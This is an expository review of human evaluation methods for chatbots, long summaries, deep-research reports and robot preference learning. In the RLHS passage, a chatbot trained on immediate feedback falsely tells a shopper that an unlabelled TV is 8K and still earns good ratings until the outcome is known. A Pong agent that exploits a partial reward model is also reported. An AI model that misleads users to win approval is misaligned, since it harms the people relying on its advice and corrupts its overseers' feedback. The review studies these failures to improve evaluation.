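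Some workers saw only the reply and the message it answered. Others also saw the previous three or seven messages, and the researchers treated seven as the full history. Workers without any history rated more replies as relevant and more as useful. For example, a user might ask for another film like the first one without naming it again. Workers who couldn't see which film the user meant tended to assume that the recommendation fitted.

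This looks like a systematic error in the chatbot's favour, similar to translators giving an ambiguous sentence the benefit of the doubt. But Siro and colleagues had no ratings from the original users, so they couldn't check which judgments were right and instead measured agreement between workers using Cohen's kappa. The last three rows of the table show the results when they replaced the history with something shorter.

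| Context shown | Agreement on relevance | Agreement on usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Three earlier messages | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Seven earlier messages | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| User's first stated preference | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| User's need, as stated by GPT-4 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Summary by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Agreement on relevance rose steadily as raters saw more history, while agreement on usefulness was highest with three messages and lowest with seven. With only 40 replies, gaps of about 0.1 could easily be due to chance.

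Siro and colleagues suggest that usefulness dropped because the full history introduced conflicting evidence. In some conversations, the reply repeated an earlier recommendation and the user then said they would watch the film. A worker who had read the history could reasonably rate the reply lower for repetition or higher because the user was pleased. Evaluator overload is an unlikely cause, since the messages averaged 14 words and the full history was only about 100 words long.

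Seeing the history also changed the labels workers chose. Workers who saw no history and workers who saw seven earlier messages gave the same relevance label 61% of the time, but the same usefulness label only 15% of the time. Random choices among three options would match about a third of the time, so the 15% match suggests that the history shifted usefulness ratings in a consistent direction.

### Short substitutes for the history

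Siro and colleagues used a simple rule to find the user's first stated preference by searching for phrases such as "looking for" and "recommend me". They also had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 write either a sentence about what the user wanted or a summary less than half as long as the conversation.

The simple rule produced the highest agreement on both qualities. It suited these conversations because users seldom changed what they wanted. In a chat that moves from comedies to horror films, the first request would mislead the evaluator. Siro and colleagues recommend language models for such cases.

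The researchers had to replace 15 GPT-4 summaries that each left out more than a third of the films mentioned. Workers also complained that the summaries didn't convey the user's emotions.

The choice of substitute affected the ratings too. Workers judged 60% of replies not useful when they saw the user's first request, but only 45% when they saw a summary. Siro and colleagues note that usefulness labels based on the first request matched labels from the other conditions less often, so workers may have agreed on a label that wasn't the most accurate.

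They report that the short substitutes took less time than the full history, but give no timings. The full history was about 100 words, so the saving can't have been large, though it could be much larger in a long chat.

### Rating each reply or the whole conversation

An evaluator can also rate single replies while knowing the earlier turns, by chatting with the bot and judging each reply as it arrives. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) compared this method with judging whole conversations with six turns per side.

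Crowd workers judged the bots in four main ways. While chatting, they either rated each reply from one bot or chose between replies from two bots. For whole conversations, they either scored their own chat from 1 to 5 at the end or read two finished chats and chose the better bot.

The researchers compared BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, with three closely related chatbots. They expected BlenderBot to be better, so they took a higher win rate for BlenderBot as a sign that an evaluation method was better at telling the bots apart. The table gives BlenderBot's win rates when people chose which bot they would prefer for a long conversation.

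| BlenderBot's opponent | Choose between replies | Choose between conversations | Rate each reply | Rate own conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bot, no minimum reply length | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Much smaller version | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| Version trained only on Reddit posts | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

No method was always best. Choosing between replies worked especially well in comparisons with the Reddit version, which often wrote things that made little sense in context. Smith and colleagues think this was obvious to people while they were chatting but easier to miss when reading someone else's chat. If so, taking part in the conversation may matter as much as the length of the segment being judged.

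The 93% is also partly due to how Smith and colleagues counted wins. Excluding the first reply, BlenderBot's reply was chosen 82% of the time. The researchers then counted each conversation as a win for the bot whose replies were chosen more often, which cancels out some random error. If five independent choices each had an 82% chance of favoring BlenderBot, it would win the majority 96% of the time.

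The high win rates for side-by-side comparison in the first row may show only that people like longer replies, not that the method is accurate. BlenderBot had to write at least 20 tokens per reply and its opponent did not, and this difference is obvious when people see the bots side by side.

The results of an evaluation can depend heavily on which reply is judged. When workers rated replies one bot at a time, they approved of 67% of first replies from both BlenderBot and the Reddit version, so judging first replies alone would have shown no difference between the two. By the sixth reply, they approved of 70% of BlenderBot's replies and 46% of the Reddit version's.

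Workers' scores for whole conversations were also more closely related to their ratings of later replies than of earlier ones, possibly because they remembered the end best.

Very long chats are impractical to read in full. For *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025), two annotators judged the quality of such chats by reading 25 turns at the beginning, 25 in the middle and 25 near the end, plus some random turns from the second half. They could judge the general style, but could notice a contradiction between two distant turns only if they had read both.

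### The user's next message

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) tested how seeing the user's reaction affects evaluators. Crowd workers rated 100 replies from the same collection of film conversations on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned the workers to see the user's next message or not.

In one conversation, a user wanted a light but thought-provoking film like *Inception* or *The Grand Budapest Hotel*, and the assistant recommended *The Matrix*. The user said this wasn't what they had in mind and asked for Christopher Nolan films. Evaluators who saw the user's response rated the recommendation less useful.

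Across all the replies, the median usefulness rating was 70 without the next message and 56 with it. The median for relevance fell only from 71 to 65, and the difference in average relevance was not significant. The median rating for how interesting the replies were rose from 37 to 50, so seeing the reaction didn't simply make workers harsher.

Seeing the next message may also have made the usefulness ratings more accurate. Their correlation with two experts' ratings of user satisfaction rose from 0.55 to 0.66, while the correlation for relevance ratings fell slightly. But if the experts also read the next message, some of the rise could come from raters and experts judging the same material.

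Siro and colleagues argue that seeing the user's next message also helps workers agree about vague or complicated requests. Without it, workers disagreed most about the usefulness of roughly 50 replies. When workers could see it, 22 of these replies moved into the half with less disagreement. But about half of the 50 would have moved there by chance, and overall agreement on usefulness barely changed.

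A user's reaction can also make a reasonable reply look bad. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan, which the chatbot couldn't have known. They used a language model to sort real reactions, and it classified only 48% as containing a lesson that applied to everyone asking the same question.

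Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested a simulated evaluator. A language model rewrote faulty replies twice, once with the user's complaint and once without it. The evaluator compared the two versions, seeing the user's original question but not the complaint. The researchers looked at cases in which only the version written with the complaint had fixed the problem.

| Faulty replies | Correct choice, large rewriting model | Correct choice, small rewriting model |
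|---|---|---|
| Errors planted by the researchers | 55% | 81% |
| Real conversations | 34% | 54% |

The evaluator could also declare a tie, so some of its failures were ties rather than votes for the worse reply. The results for real conversations are less certain because another program labeled which replies had fixed the problem, and its labels agreed poorly with human annotation (kappa 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors).

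These failures might help explain why *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that using the content of users' reactions improved a model's performance on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that such reactions seem less useful than they are because evaluators often miss the resulting improvements.

### Questions that pay off later

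Some replies are useful only because of what comes next. A chatbot that gets an ambiguous question about football can guess which sport the user means or ask. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that evaluators who compare these two replies without seeing what follows prefer the guess because it looks like a complete answer.

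They propose letting evaluators answer the chatbot's question and read its next reply before choosing. To test this, they trained three language models to ask clarifying questions, using simulated users and factual questions. They scored answers from 0 to 100 with F1, which rewards finding the right answers and penalises wrong ones. Models trained on judgments of the later answer scored 33 to 37, while those trained using a reward model that judged only the first reply scored 28 to 31.

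The extra turn may not account for the whole gain, because the judgments of later answers used a list of correct answers that the reward model didn't have. Another method that also used later answers but scored them differently did slightly worse than the reward model for one of the three language models. The experiment also can't show how often real people undervalue clarifying questions.

### Advice rated before and after its outcome

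When evaluators rate advice immediately, they have to guess how well it will work, and a chatbot can influence that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 200 people rate a shopping chatbot before and after they knew the outcome.

Each participant considered one purchase, such as a television that had to have 8K resolution. The product features were hidden, so participants had to ask the chatbot about them. They then bought something or left, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Finally, buyers decided whether to keep the item or return it.

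The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to a chatbot trained on immediate feedback. The others used one trained on *hindsight* feedback, which an evaluator gives after seeing an outcome. A language model gave both kinds of training feedback, but people gave all the ratings in the table.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
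| Rating after outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Return rate | 64% | 23% |

Benefit was −1 for buying an item that lacked the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable item, it was the lowest price among suitable items divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable item scored 1.

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before the outcome, but the ratings differed by more than a point afterwards. Among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the first rating did not correlate significantly with how much they had benefited. Collecting more first ratings would therefore not have revealed which chatbot gave better advice.

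Part of the drop may come from how the researchers asked for the second rating. The first rating was about satisfaction on the spot. For the second, the researchers had just told buyers whether the item was suitable, and they asked about long-term satisfaction. This doesn't affect the difference in benefit, which depends on what people bought and not on their ratings.

An example with a simulated customer shows how immediate feedback can reward bad advice. The customer wanted the cheapest 8K television. The cheapest television in the shop cost $1,010, but its description didn't give a resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback said it was 8K, and the customer bought it. The other chatbot correctly recommended a $1,438 model.

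### When a model supplies the outcome

Waiting for real outcomes can be slow, and letting people suffer from bad advice can be unethical. So during training, Liang and colleagues used a language model to simulate the outcomes. One objection is that the evaluator's judgment then depends on consequences the model generated. This objection applies to the training method but not to the drop in people's ratings, because participants learned whether the products really met their requirements.

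Liang and colleagues respond that the simulator can be wrong without rewarding the chatbot for lying. If the simulator doesn't have access to the conversation, the chatbot can't improve the outcome by exaggerating. They also used the chatbot's own, smaller model as the simulator. In one set of simulated tests, the average benefit was 0.12 with this simulator and 0.18 with a larger one, compared with −0.71 for immediate feedback.

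This is a good answer to the worry about exaggeration, but a simulator can still make systematic errors. If it wrongly simulates every television from one brand as having 8K resolution, the chatbot could get good feedback for recommending that brand, however honestly it describes the products. It is also much easier to simulate shopping for a listed feature than to predict whether someone will be happy with a career change.

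Showing more of the future reduces the largest possible error, as in Assmus and colleagues' formula for clips. With the same discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, Liang and colleagues' proof implies that the largest possible error in comparing two pieces of advice falls from 9 with no hindsight to about 1.1 with 20 steps of hindsight. The proof assumes that the steps shown are accurate.

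An evaluator who learns the true outcome can still miss an error. In another simulated example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950, but the chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 one did. The customer bought that model, which met the requirement, but the purchase's benefit score would be 0.81 because the customer paid $180 too much. An evaluator who learns only whether the purchased dishwasher has adjustable racks can't detect the overpayment. Liang and colleagues also trained a chatbot with an evaluator that saw the full information, which would include the cheaper model's adjustable racks.

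## Long summaries judged from a sample of their claims

A 200-word summary of a story contains about twenty claims, and checking just one can mean searching thousands of words of the original. Researchers who build summarising systems often skip this work. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers that tested systems on datasets whose summaries average at least 150 words, and found that 73% had no human evaluation of long summaries. Of the 162 papers, 101 had no human evaluation at all, and another 17 had it only for short summaries.

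In 37 of the other 44 papers, evaluators judged each summary as a whole, for example by giving it one score. Only 12 of the 44 reported how well the evaluators agreed.

### Judging clause by clause

Krishna and colleagues tested a more detailed way to measure *faithfulness*, or whether the source supports a summary's claims. They split each sentence at conjunctions and punctuation into roughly clause-length units. The evaluator saw the summary with one unit highlighted and decided whether the source supported that unit. The summary's score was the share of units judged to be supported.

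In one example, a summary says that Lemuel knocks down Retief. In the story, Retief knocks down Lemuel, so someone judging that clause alone would mark it as incorrect. Someone scoring the whole summary would have to notice the swap and then decide how many points to deduct.

The researchers used 120 summaries from two datasets. SQuALITY contains science fiction stories of about 5,200 words, with summaries averaging 227 words. PubMed contains biomedical articles of about 3,100 words, with summaries averaging 205 words. People wrote some of the summaries, and AI models wrote the rest. Three freelancers judged every clause, and three evaluators also scored each summary as a whole. The table shows the average standard deviation between evaluators' scores for the same summary, on a 100-point scale.

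| Summaries | One score for the whole | Average of clause judgments |
|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| PubMed | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| PubMed, with copying limited | 11.7 | 9.3 |

The models tended to copy from the articles, so the researchers stopped them from copying long runs of words in half of the machine summaries. Clause-level judging helped least on these summaries (last row), perhaps because a reworded claim is harder to match to its source.

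A smaller spread doesn't necessarily mean people judged more accurately. Suppose a summary has 25 clauses and each evaluator gets a random 10% of them wrong. Many of the mistakes cancel out, so the evaluators' scores have a standard deviation of only 6 points. A person who gives one overall score doesn't benefit from this averaging, and may also be stricter or more lenient than others, as translation evaluators often are.

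The summarising systems ranked in the same order whether their summaries were judged whole or clause by clause. This suggests that the disagreement over whole summaries was mostly random error, which clause-level judging reduces without needing more summaries.

### Judging half of the clauses

Clause-level judging is slow. In a later test, evaluators took a median of 41 seconds per clause, or about 17 minutes for 25 clauses. Krishna and colleagues therefore checked how scores would change if each evaluator judged only a random part of each summary. They discarded some of the judgments they already had and compared the resulting scores with those from the full set.

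Kendall's tau measured the match between the two sets of scores. It is the share of pairs of summaries that both sets put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. With half of the clauses, tau was between 0.78 and 0.89, though the paper's abstract gives only the 0.89. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.89 means that about 94% of pairs kept their order, and 0.78 means 89% did.

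Some of this match is guaranteed, because the half is part of the whole it is compared with. The evaluators had also worked through every clause, and they became much faster after the first fifth of a summary as they got to know the source. Someone who judged only half would have less time to learn the source.

The spread between evaluators rose by 30% to 40%. This is close to the 41% increase expected from halving the number of judgments, which multiplies random error by the square root of two. On PubMed, judging 30% of the clauses or fewer gave a larger spread than scoring the summary as a whole.

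### What a random sample misses

A random sample can give a good estimate of a summary's average accuracy and still miss its only serious error. If a summary makes 40 claims and one is false, its true score is 97.5%. An evaluator who judges a random 20 of them will give it 95% if the false claim is in the sample and 100% if it isn't. Either score is only 2.5 points off, but half the time the evaluator never sees the false claim.

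If five claims are false, the chance of missing them all is

(20/40) × (19/39) × (18/38) × (17/37) × (16/36) ≈ 2.4%

| False claims among 40 | Chance that a random 20 include none | Chance that a random 10 include none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 24% | 56% |
| 3 | 12% | 41% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 3.5% |

Krishna and colleagues gave each evaluator a different random sample, which makes it less likely that a claim goes unjudged. If three people each judge their own random half, the chance that nobody sees a particular claim falls to 12.5%. But often only one person sees it, so there is no second judgment to compare with theirs.

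They acknowledge that partial judging may not work well for summaries with very few errors, but say that the systems of the time made many, though other systems make fewer. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences of clinical notes written by language models. The clinicians found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences, and 44% of those inventions could have affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment, or about one sentence in 155. Someone who checked 100 randomly chosen sentences would have a 52% chance of finding none of these more serious errors.

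Random sampling keeps evaluators from systematically missing errors that cluster in one part of a text. An evaluator who reads only the first half to save time will miss errors that tend to occur near the end. This may matter in medicine, because *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a study of 100 hospital visits, suggests that different types of error occur in different parts of a summary.

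### Highlighting the source

Another way to save effort is to show evaluators which parts of the source to read. Krishna and colleagues took human-written summaries of SQuALITY stories and altered 50 clauses, for example by swapping names or adding a "not". Evaluators judged these and 50 unaltered clauses with no highlighting in the source, with passages highlighted by a program called SuperPAL, or with passages the researchers had highlighted by hand.

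| Highlighting | Accuracy | Median time per clause | Median time, first five clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 41 s | 116 s |
| By program | 92% | 48 s | 85 s |
| By hand | 92% | 40 s | 60 s |

Highlighting helped evaluators judge the first few clauses faster but had almost no effect overall, probably because they soon knew the story well enough to find the relevant passages themselves. Accuracy was also already at 93%, which left little room for improvement. The result might have been different with subtler errors.

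Evaluators said highlights helped least when a claim was false. This makes sense because an invented event has no passage to highlight, so the evaluator has to search the whole source before concluding that it isn't there. Most of those questioned said they couldn't have judged the claims from the highlights alone.

### Errors that evaluators agree to miss

*STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak et al., 2024) tested whether close agreement means that evaluators have found the errors. Three freelancers labelled every sentence in 96 AI-written summaries of short stories. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.85. The researchers counted a summary as unfaithful if at least two freelancers marked the same sentence, which gave 35 unfaithful summaries.

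They then looked for errors in two other ways. Three of the researchers judged the summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements. Three new freelancers judged them using a list of possible errors that GPT-4 suggested. After the researchers removed false alarms from the GPT-4 group, the combined total was 60 unfaithful summaries. The sentence-by-sentence method had missed 25 of them.

Many of the missed errors were small. In one story a man rejects the heroine and his husband then insults her, but the summary has the same man do both. The two-vote requirement may also have hidden some errors, since it discarded anything that only one person noticed.

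No group found every error. The researchers missed 11 of the 35 summaries that the freelancers had flagged, and people sometimes believed GPT-4's suggestion that a correct statement was wrong. The 50% chance of missing a single false claim is therefore an underestimate, because it assumes that evaluators recognise every false claim they see.

### What no single clause contains

Evaluators who check each clause of a summary against the source will miss events that the summary leaves out, so a one-sentence summary of a novel can get a perfect faithfulness score. In Asgari and colleagues' study, the omission rate was 3.45%, more than twice the rate of invented content.

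To find omissions, evaluators have to start from the source. *UniSumEval* (2024) does this by listing the source's key facts and measuring what share of them a reader could learn from the summary. Unlike checking the summary's clauses, this requires someone to decide which facts are important.

In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) found omissions by asking readers to comment on whole summaries. They hired 14 people who had already read recently published novels, so they didn't have to pay anyone to read a book of around 120,000 tokens. GPT-4 split 130 AI-written summaries of 26 books into 3,158 claims that each made sense on their own. The readers judged every claim and then commented on each summary. The five summaries of one book took them about 11 hours.

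The annotators rated about 90% of the claims by the best model, Claude 3 Opus, as faithful, but they commented that every model's summaries left out important events, details or themes. Even the two strongest models gave too much space to the ends of books and too little to the beginnings. A summary could therefore give a misleading idea of the book even if every claim about the ending was true.

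A summary can also mislead by presenting true events in the wrong order. Suppose Mike is violent towards Amy, Amy leaves him, and she later goes out with John. A summary that mentions the outing before the violence implies that the outing provoked Mike. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, used a language model to write such summaries. They then tested whether automatic evaluators scored accurate summaries higher than misleading ones, on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

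A language model scored 50.5% when it checked facts separately and 64.2% when it judged the whole text at once. Separating the facts removed the only evidence of the deception, but judging the whole text was also far from reliable.

These results come from simulated evaluators and may not apply to people. A person judging a highlighted clause can still read the rest of the summary, just as a translation evaluator can see the sentences around the one being scored. But an evaluator asked only whether the source supports the clause cannot report that the summary's order is misleading.

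An average also gives every clause equal weight. Getting a minor character's job wrong lowers the score as much as naming the wrong murderer. Krishna and colleagues considered giving important clauses more weight, but noted that importance is hard to define consistently and depends on the reader.

### Choosing which outputs people judge

Evaluators can also save time by judging fewer summaries. Researchers usually choose these at random, but some texts are more useful than others for comparing systems. If every system summarises an article equally well, judging those summaries does little to show which system is better overall.

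Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, looked for ways to choose more informative texts. One method scores every system's output with a program and picks the texts on which the systems' ranking is closest to their overall ranking. Another picks the texts on which the systems' outputs vary most. Robotics researchers similarly choose clips for which a reward model's predictions are uncertain.

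Zouhar and colleagues tested the methods on existing human scores. On translation data from 2023, choosing texts by ranking required 71% as many texts as random choice to rank the systems equally well, and choosing by variety required 77%. On a set of summaries, choosing by ranking again required 71%.

Choosing the texts with the lowest automatic scores worked less well for translation, where it required 85% as many texts. People also tended to take longer to judge difficult texts, so the percentage of time saved would be even smaller.

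Scoring programs that only compared the wording of outputs with a reference text did no better than random selection. Even a good program can miss some kinds of error, and Zouhar and colleagues warn that people may then never see them. Suppose five of 40 summaries contain a kind of error that the program can't detect. A random half will almost always include at least one of the five. If the program selects the 20 summaries it scores lowest, it may leave out all five every time, and hiring more evaluators to read the same 20 won't reveal those errors.

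These methods are also designed to rank systems, not to measure how good each system is. A set of unusually difficult texts would make every system look worse than it is.

### How well experts agree about research reports

The same problems are larger in reports by "deep research" systems, which search for sources and write long answers with citations. One report can contain hundreds of claims. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had experts read and rank three reports on the same question. The questions were mostly in computer science, and each set of reports took 45 to 50 minutes. When two experts compared the same pair of reports, they agreed only 55% of the time. Counting ties more leniently raised agreement to 82.9%.

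Other studies found somewhat better agreement about overall quality. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes the human ratings for DeepResearch Bench, a test introduced in 2025. Three experts scored each of 200 reports on four qualities, including insight and readability. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports that three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports, and that they agreed more about reports on law than reports on the arts.

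*DRBench Pro* (2026) replaced the overall judgment with narrow questions. Annotators decided whether a report satisfied each criterion fully, partly or not at all, with an average of about 300 criteria per report.

| Study | What evaluators judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | Ranking of three reports | 55% of pairs |
| *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* | Four scores per report | 68% |
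| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Better of two reports | 71% (kappa 0.43) |
| *DRBench Pro* | About 300 criteria per report | Kappa 0.84 |

The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the reports and the ways of counting agreement differ. But they fit Krishna and colleagues' finding that people agree more on narrow questions. A list of criteria can also reveal omissions if its author has thought of what a good report should include. But it doesn't show that a report is true, because *DRBench Pro*'s annotators judged only what was in the text and were told not to fill gaps from their own knowledge.

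Disagreement about overall quality isn't always a mistake. Hwang and colleagues found that some experts cared more about citations and others about relevance. They also asked experts to choose five to eight central claims in each report and check the citations for them. An AI judge chose its own claims to check. When comparing how well the citations supported the claims, the experts and the AI judge agreed 50% to 63% of the time. In a follow-up, both checked the same claims, and agreement rose to between 69% and 75%. So some of the disagreement probably came from looking at different parts of the report.

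In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) measured experts' accuracy rather than their agreement with each other. PhD students checked reports on topics in which they had published. A difficult claim could take hours to check, and attention had faded over long sessions in a pilot, so the researchers selected about 40 claims per report instead of having every claim checked. They favoured claims that were important and likely to be wrong. This makes serious errors easier to find than random sampling would, but the selected claims will tend to include a higher share of false ones than the whole report.

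A quarter of the claims the students checked were hidden tests with known answers. Of these 143 test claims, 120 were false, so rejecting every one would have scored 84%. The students got only 60.8% right, so most of their mistakes must have been accepting false claims.

The students then reviewed the verdicts and evidence of three AI fact-checkers, one after another, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy on the test claims rose to 80.4% after the first and 90.9% after the third. The improvement probably didn't come from a second look alone, because in the 11.2% of first-round cases where the student and the AI were both wrong, no student corrected the mistake. In another 2.8% of first-round cases, a wrong AI verdict led students to drop a correct answer.

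## Clips chosen by the learning system or by researchers

A robot in training produces far more video than anyone can watch, so people compare only a selection of clips. Researchers often let the learning program pick the comparisons that it predicts will most improve its reward model. People may find those comparisons especially hard.

### Choosing pairs by disagreement

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models instead of one. Each learned from a different random sample of the answers collected so far, so their predictions differed most where those answers left room for doubt. The program chose new comparisons in three steps:

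1. It drew ten times as many random pairs of clips as it needed.
2. Each model predicted how likely the evaluator was to prefer the left clip.
3. People saw the tenth of the pairs on which the three predictions varied most.

Under this rule, a pair with predictions of 90%, 50% and 10% is a stronger candidate than one with three predictions of 50%, which are identical even though each is as uncertain as possible.

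The researchers compared choosing clips by disagreement with choosing them at random, on both the robot tasks and the Atari games. They report that it "actually impairs performance" in some tasks, but they don't name those tasks or give figures for the harm, and they show the results only as learning curves. They call the method a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how valuable each answer would be.

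A simulated evaluator supplied all the labels for this comparison. It always favoured the clip with more reward, however small the difference, so human mistakes can't have caused the harm.

### Clips that no longer match the agent's behaviour

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, note that elaborate rules for selecting clips often barely beat random choice, and offer an explanation that doesn't depend on people misjudging clips. Programs usually choose clips from a large store of the agent's past behaviour, much of which the agent no longer produces. In their illustration, a robot is learning to grasp blocks, but the person gives feedback about not harming humans, which is correct but doesn't help the robot learn to grasp.

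In one test, an agent had to cross a square to reach a goal. Segments picked at random or by disagreement typically lay outside the area the agent was currently visiting. Choosing segments from its most recent attempts improved learning considerably. In simulated walking tasks, performance declined when 20% or 50% of the pairs came from the whole store of attempts instead. These tests measured how well agents learned and did not measure how accurately people judged the segments.

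Christiano and colleagues tried a more extreme version, in which all the comparisons came from the beginning of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played extremely long, repetitive volleys. The simulated evaluator had judged every comparison correctly, but the reward model learned only part of the game's reward from the early clips.

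### Why the chosen pairs look alike

When real people judge the clips, a further problem is that choosing by disagreement tends to favour pairs that are almost equally good, as *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) shows. The proof, which uses an approximation, assumes that each model's estimate of a clip's total reward contains a random error of the same typical size for every clip. These errors determine which clip a model favours when the two are nearly equal, but seldom change it when they differ a lot.

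In the example below, model A overestimates the left clip's lead by 2 points, model B estimates it correctly, and model C underestimates it by 2. The percentages come from the Bradley–Terry rule.

| | Left clip's true lead | Model A | Model B | Model C | Variance of predictions | Evaluator picks the better clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | 0.2 | 90% | 55% | 14% | 0.096 | 55% |
| Clear difference | 3 | 99% | 95% | 73% | 0.013 | 95% |

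The program would show people the near-tie. Models A and C predict opposite choices, so a reliable answer would be useful, but the evaluator is barely better than a coin toss. An answer for the left clip favours model A over model C by about 6 to 1, and an answer for the right clip favours C over A by about 9 to 1. The two answers nearly cancel out because they are almost equally common.

The clear difference is easier to judge but less informative, because all three models already favour the left clip.

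When two clips are almost equally good, people's mistakes are mostly random, so they mainly waste answers. The mistakes could become systematic if people chose between such clips based on something irrelevant, such as which robot looks livelier.

Answering "tie" would avoid much of the problem. A tie counts half for each side, so it would pull models A and C towards 50%, close to the true figure of 55%. A forced choice gives the program no record that the evaluator saw no difference.

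The proof also depends on the models' errors being equally large for all clips. If the models make bigger errors about unfamiliar behaviour, selecting clips by disagreement could sometimes favour ones that look very different.

### How people do on close pairs

Mu and colleagues tested whether people make more mistakes when two clips have similar rewards. Labellers watched pairs of 1.5-second clips of simulated robots and chose the clip that better achieved a goal, such as running as fast as possible. They judged 60 pairs at each level of reward difference, and the researchers compared their choices with the true rewards.

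Mistakes became more common as the difference shrank. The researchers published the error rates as a graph, without exact figures. With 60 answers per level, each rate has a margin of error of up to 13 percentage points, so the overall trend is more reliable than any single point.

The researchers labelled the pairs themselves. They knew the tasks well, so contractors would probably make more mistakes on the same pairs. They also expected close pairs to be difficult, which could have affected their judgments. The test supports the general idea that close pairs are harder to judge, but its error rates may not apply to other evaluators.

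Some of the mistakes may have come from incomplete instructions rather than a failure to see a difference. The instructions for the running task mentioned a speed threshold but said its exact value was unknown, so a labeller could judge the speeds correctly and still disagree with the true reward.

Close pairs are hard to judge, which may also help explain why human labels often did slightly worse than simulated ones in Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments. The program chose pairs by disagreement for both kinds of evaluator, but only the simulated one could always tell which of two nearly equal clips was better.

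### Asking easier questions

Some methods take into account how well people can answer. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, imagine a household robot learning how fast its user wants it to reach for a plate. The best speed could be anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. Asking the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 would, in theory, rule out half the possibilities, but the user can't see the difference.

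A popular method called *volume removal* leads to questions like this. It selects the question whose answer should rule out the most possibilities about what the user wants. For a pair of clips, this means a pair where the program, on average, gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred. Bıyık and colleagues prove that two identical clips get the highest possible score. They explain that the method works in practice because its search often stops at another pair before finding an identical one.

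They recommend choosing the question with the highest *information gain*:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the program knew what the user wanted

The second term measures how hard the question is for the user. Both terms are in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Two identical clips score 1 − 1 = 0, because even someone with clear preferences has to guess. A pair scores 1 − 0 = 1 if it splits the possibilities evenly and everyone finds it easy.

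To see how much difficulty matters, suppose the program has ten equally likely theories about what the user wants. In a hard question, one clip scores 0.2 points higher under five of the theories, and the other clip scores 0.2 points higher under the other five. In an easy question, one clip scores 3 points higher under eight theories, and the other scores 3 points higher under the remaining two.

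| | Information if people never erred | Chance of a correct answer | Information with Bradley–Terry errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard question | 1.00 bit | 55% | 0.007 bits |
| Easy question | 0.72 bits | 95% | 0.50 bits |

The hard question would be better for a perfect evaluator, but with realistic mistakes, the easy one provides about 70 times as much information.

Bıyık and colleagues found that information gain led to faster learning than volume removal in simulations. In a user study, participants reported that the information gain questions were easier, both in simulated tasks and with a physical Fetch robot. The method can also stop asking questions when the expected information no longer justifies the burden of asking, such as the user's time.

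But information gain avoids hard questions only if the program estimates that they are hard. If we treat the three models in the earlier example as equally likely theories, the near-tie scores 0.31 bits and the clear difference only 0.10. The near-tie scores higher because models A and C both predict with high confidence that it is easy to judge.

### Choosing clips that differ more

Mu and colleagues tried to make the clips more distinct. Their agent first practises a range of behaviours without any reward. The program then prioritises pairs of clips that come from behaviours with different predicted performance and on which the reward models disagree. It scales the performance difference and the disagreement from 0 to 1, adds 1 to each and multiplies the results. A pair with maximum disagreement but no difference in predicted performance scores 2 × 1 = 2, while a pair with 0.6 on both measures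 scores 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56.

The researchers again acted as the labellers when comparing the new method with three others, giving 20 answers in each of three runs per method. Their choices matched the true reward more often on the pairs that the new method selected.

They also used a simulated evaluator that guessed at random when two attempts had similar total rewards. The table shows the share of pairs on which it did not guess.

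| Task | Chosen by disagreement | Chosen by the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged "cheetah" running | 33% | 48% |
| Two-legged walker running | 24% | 46% |
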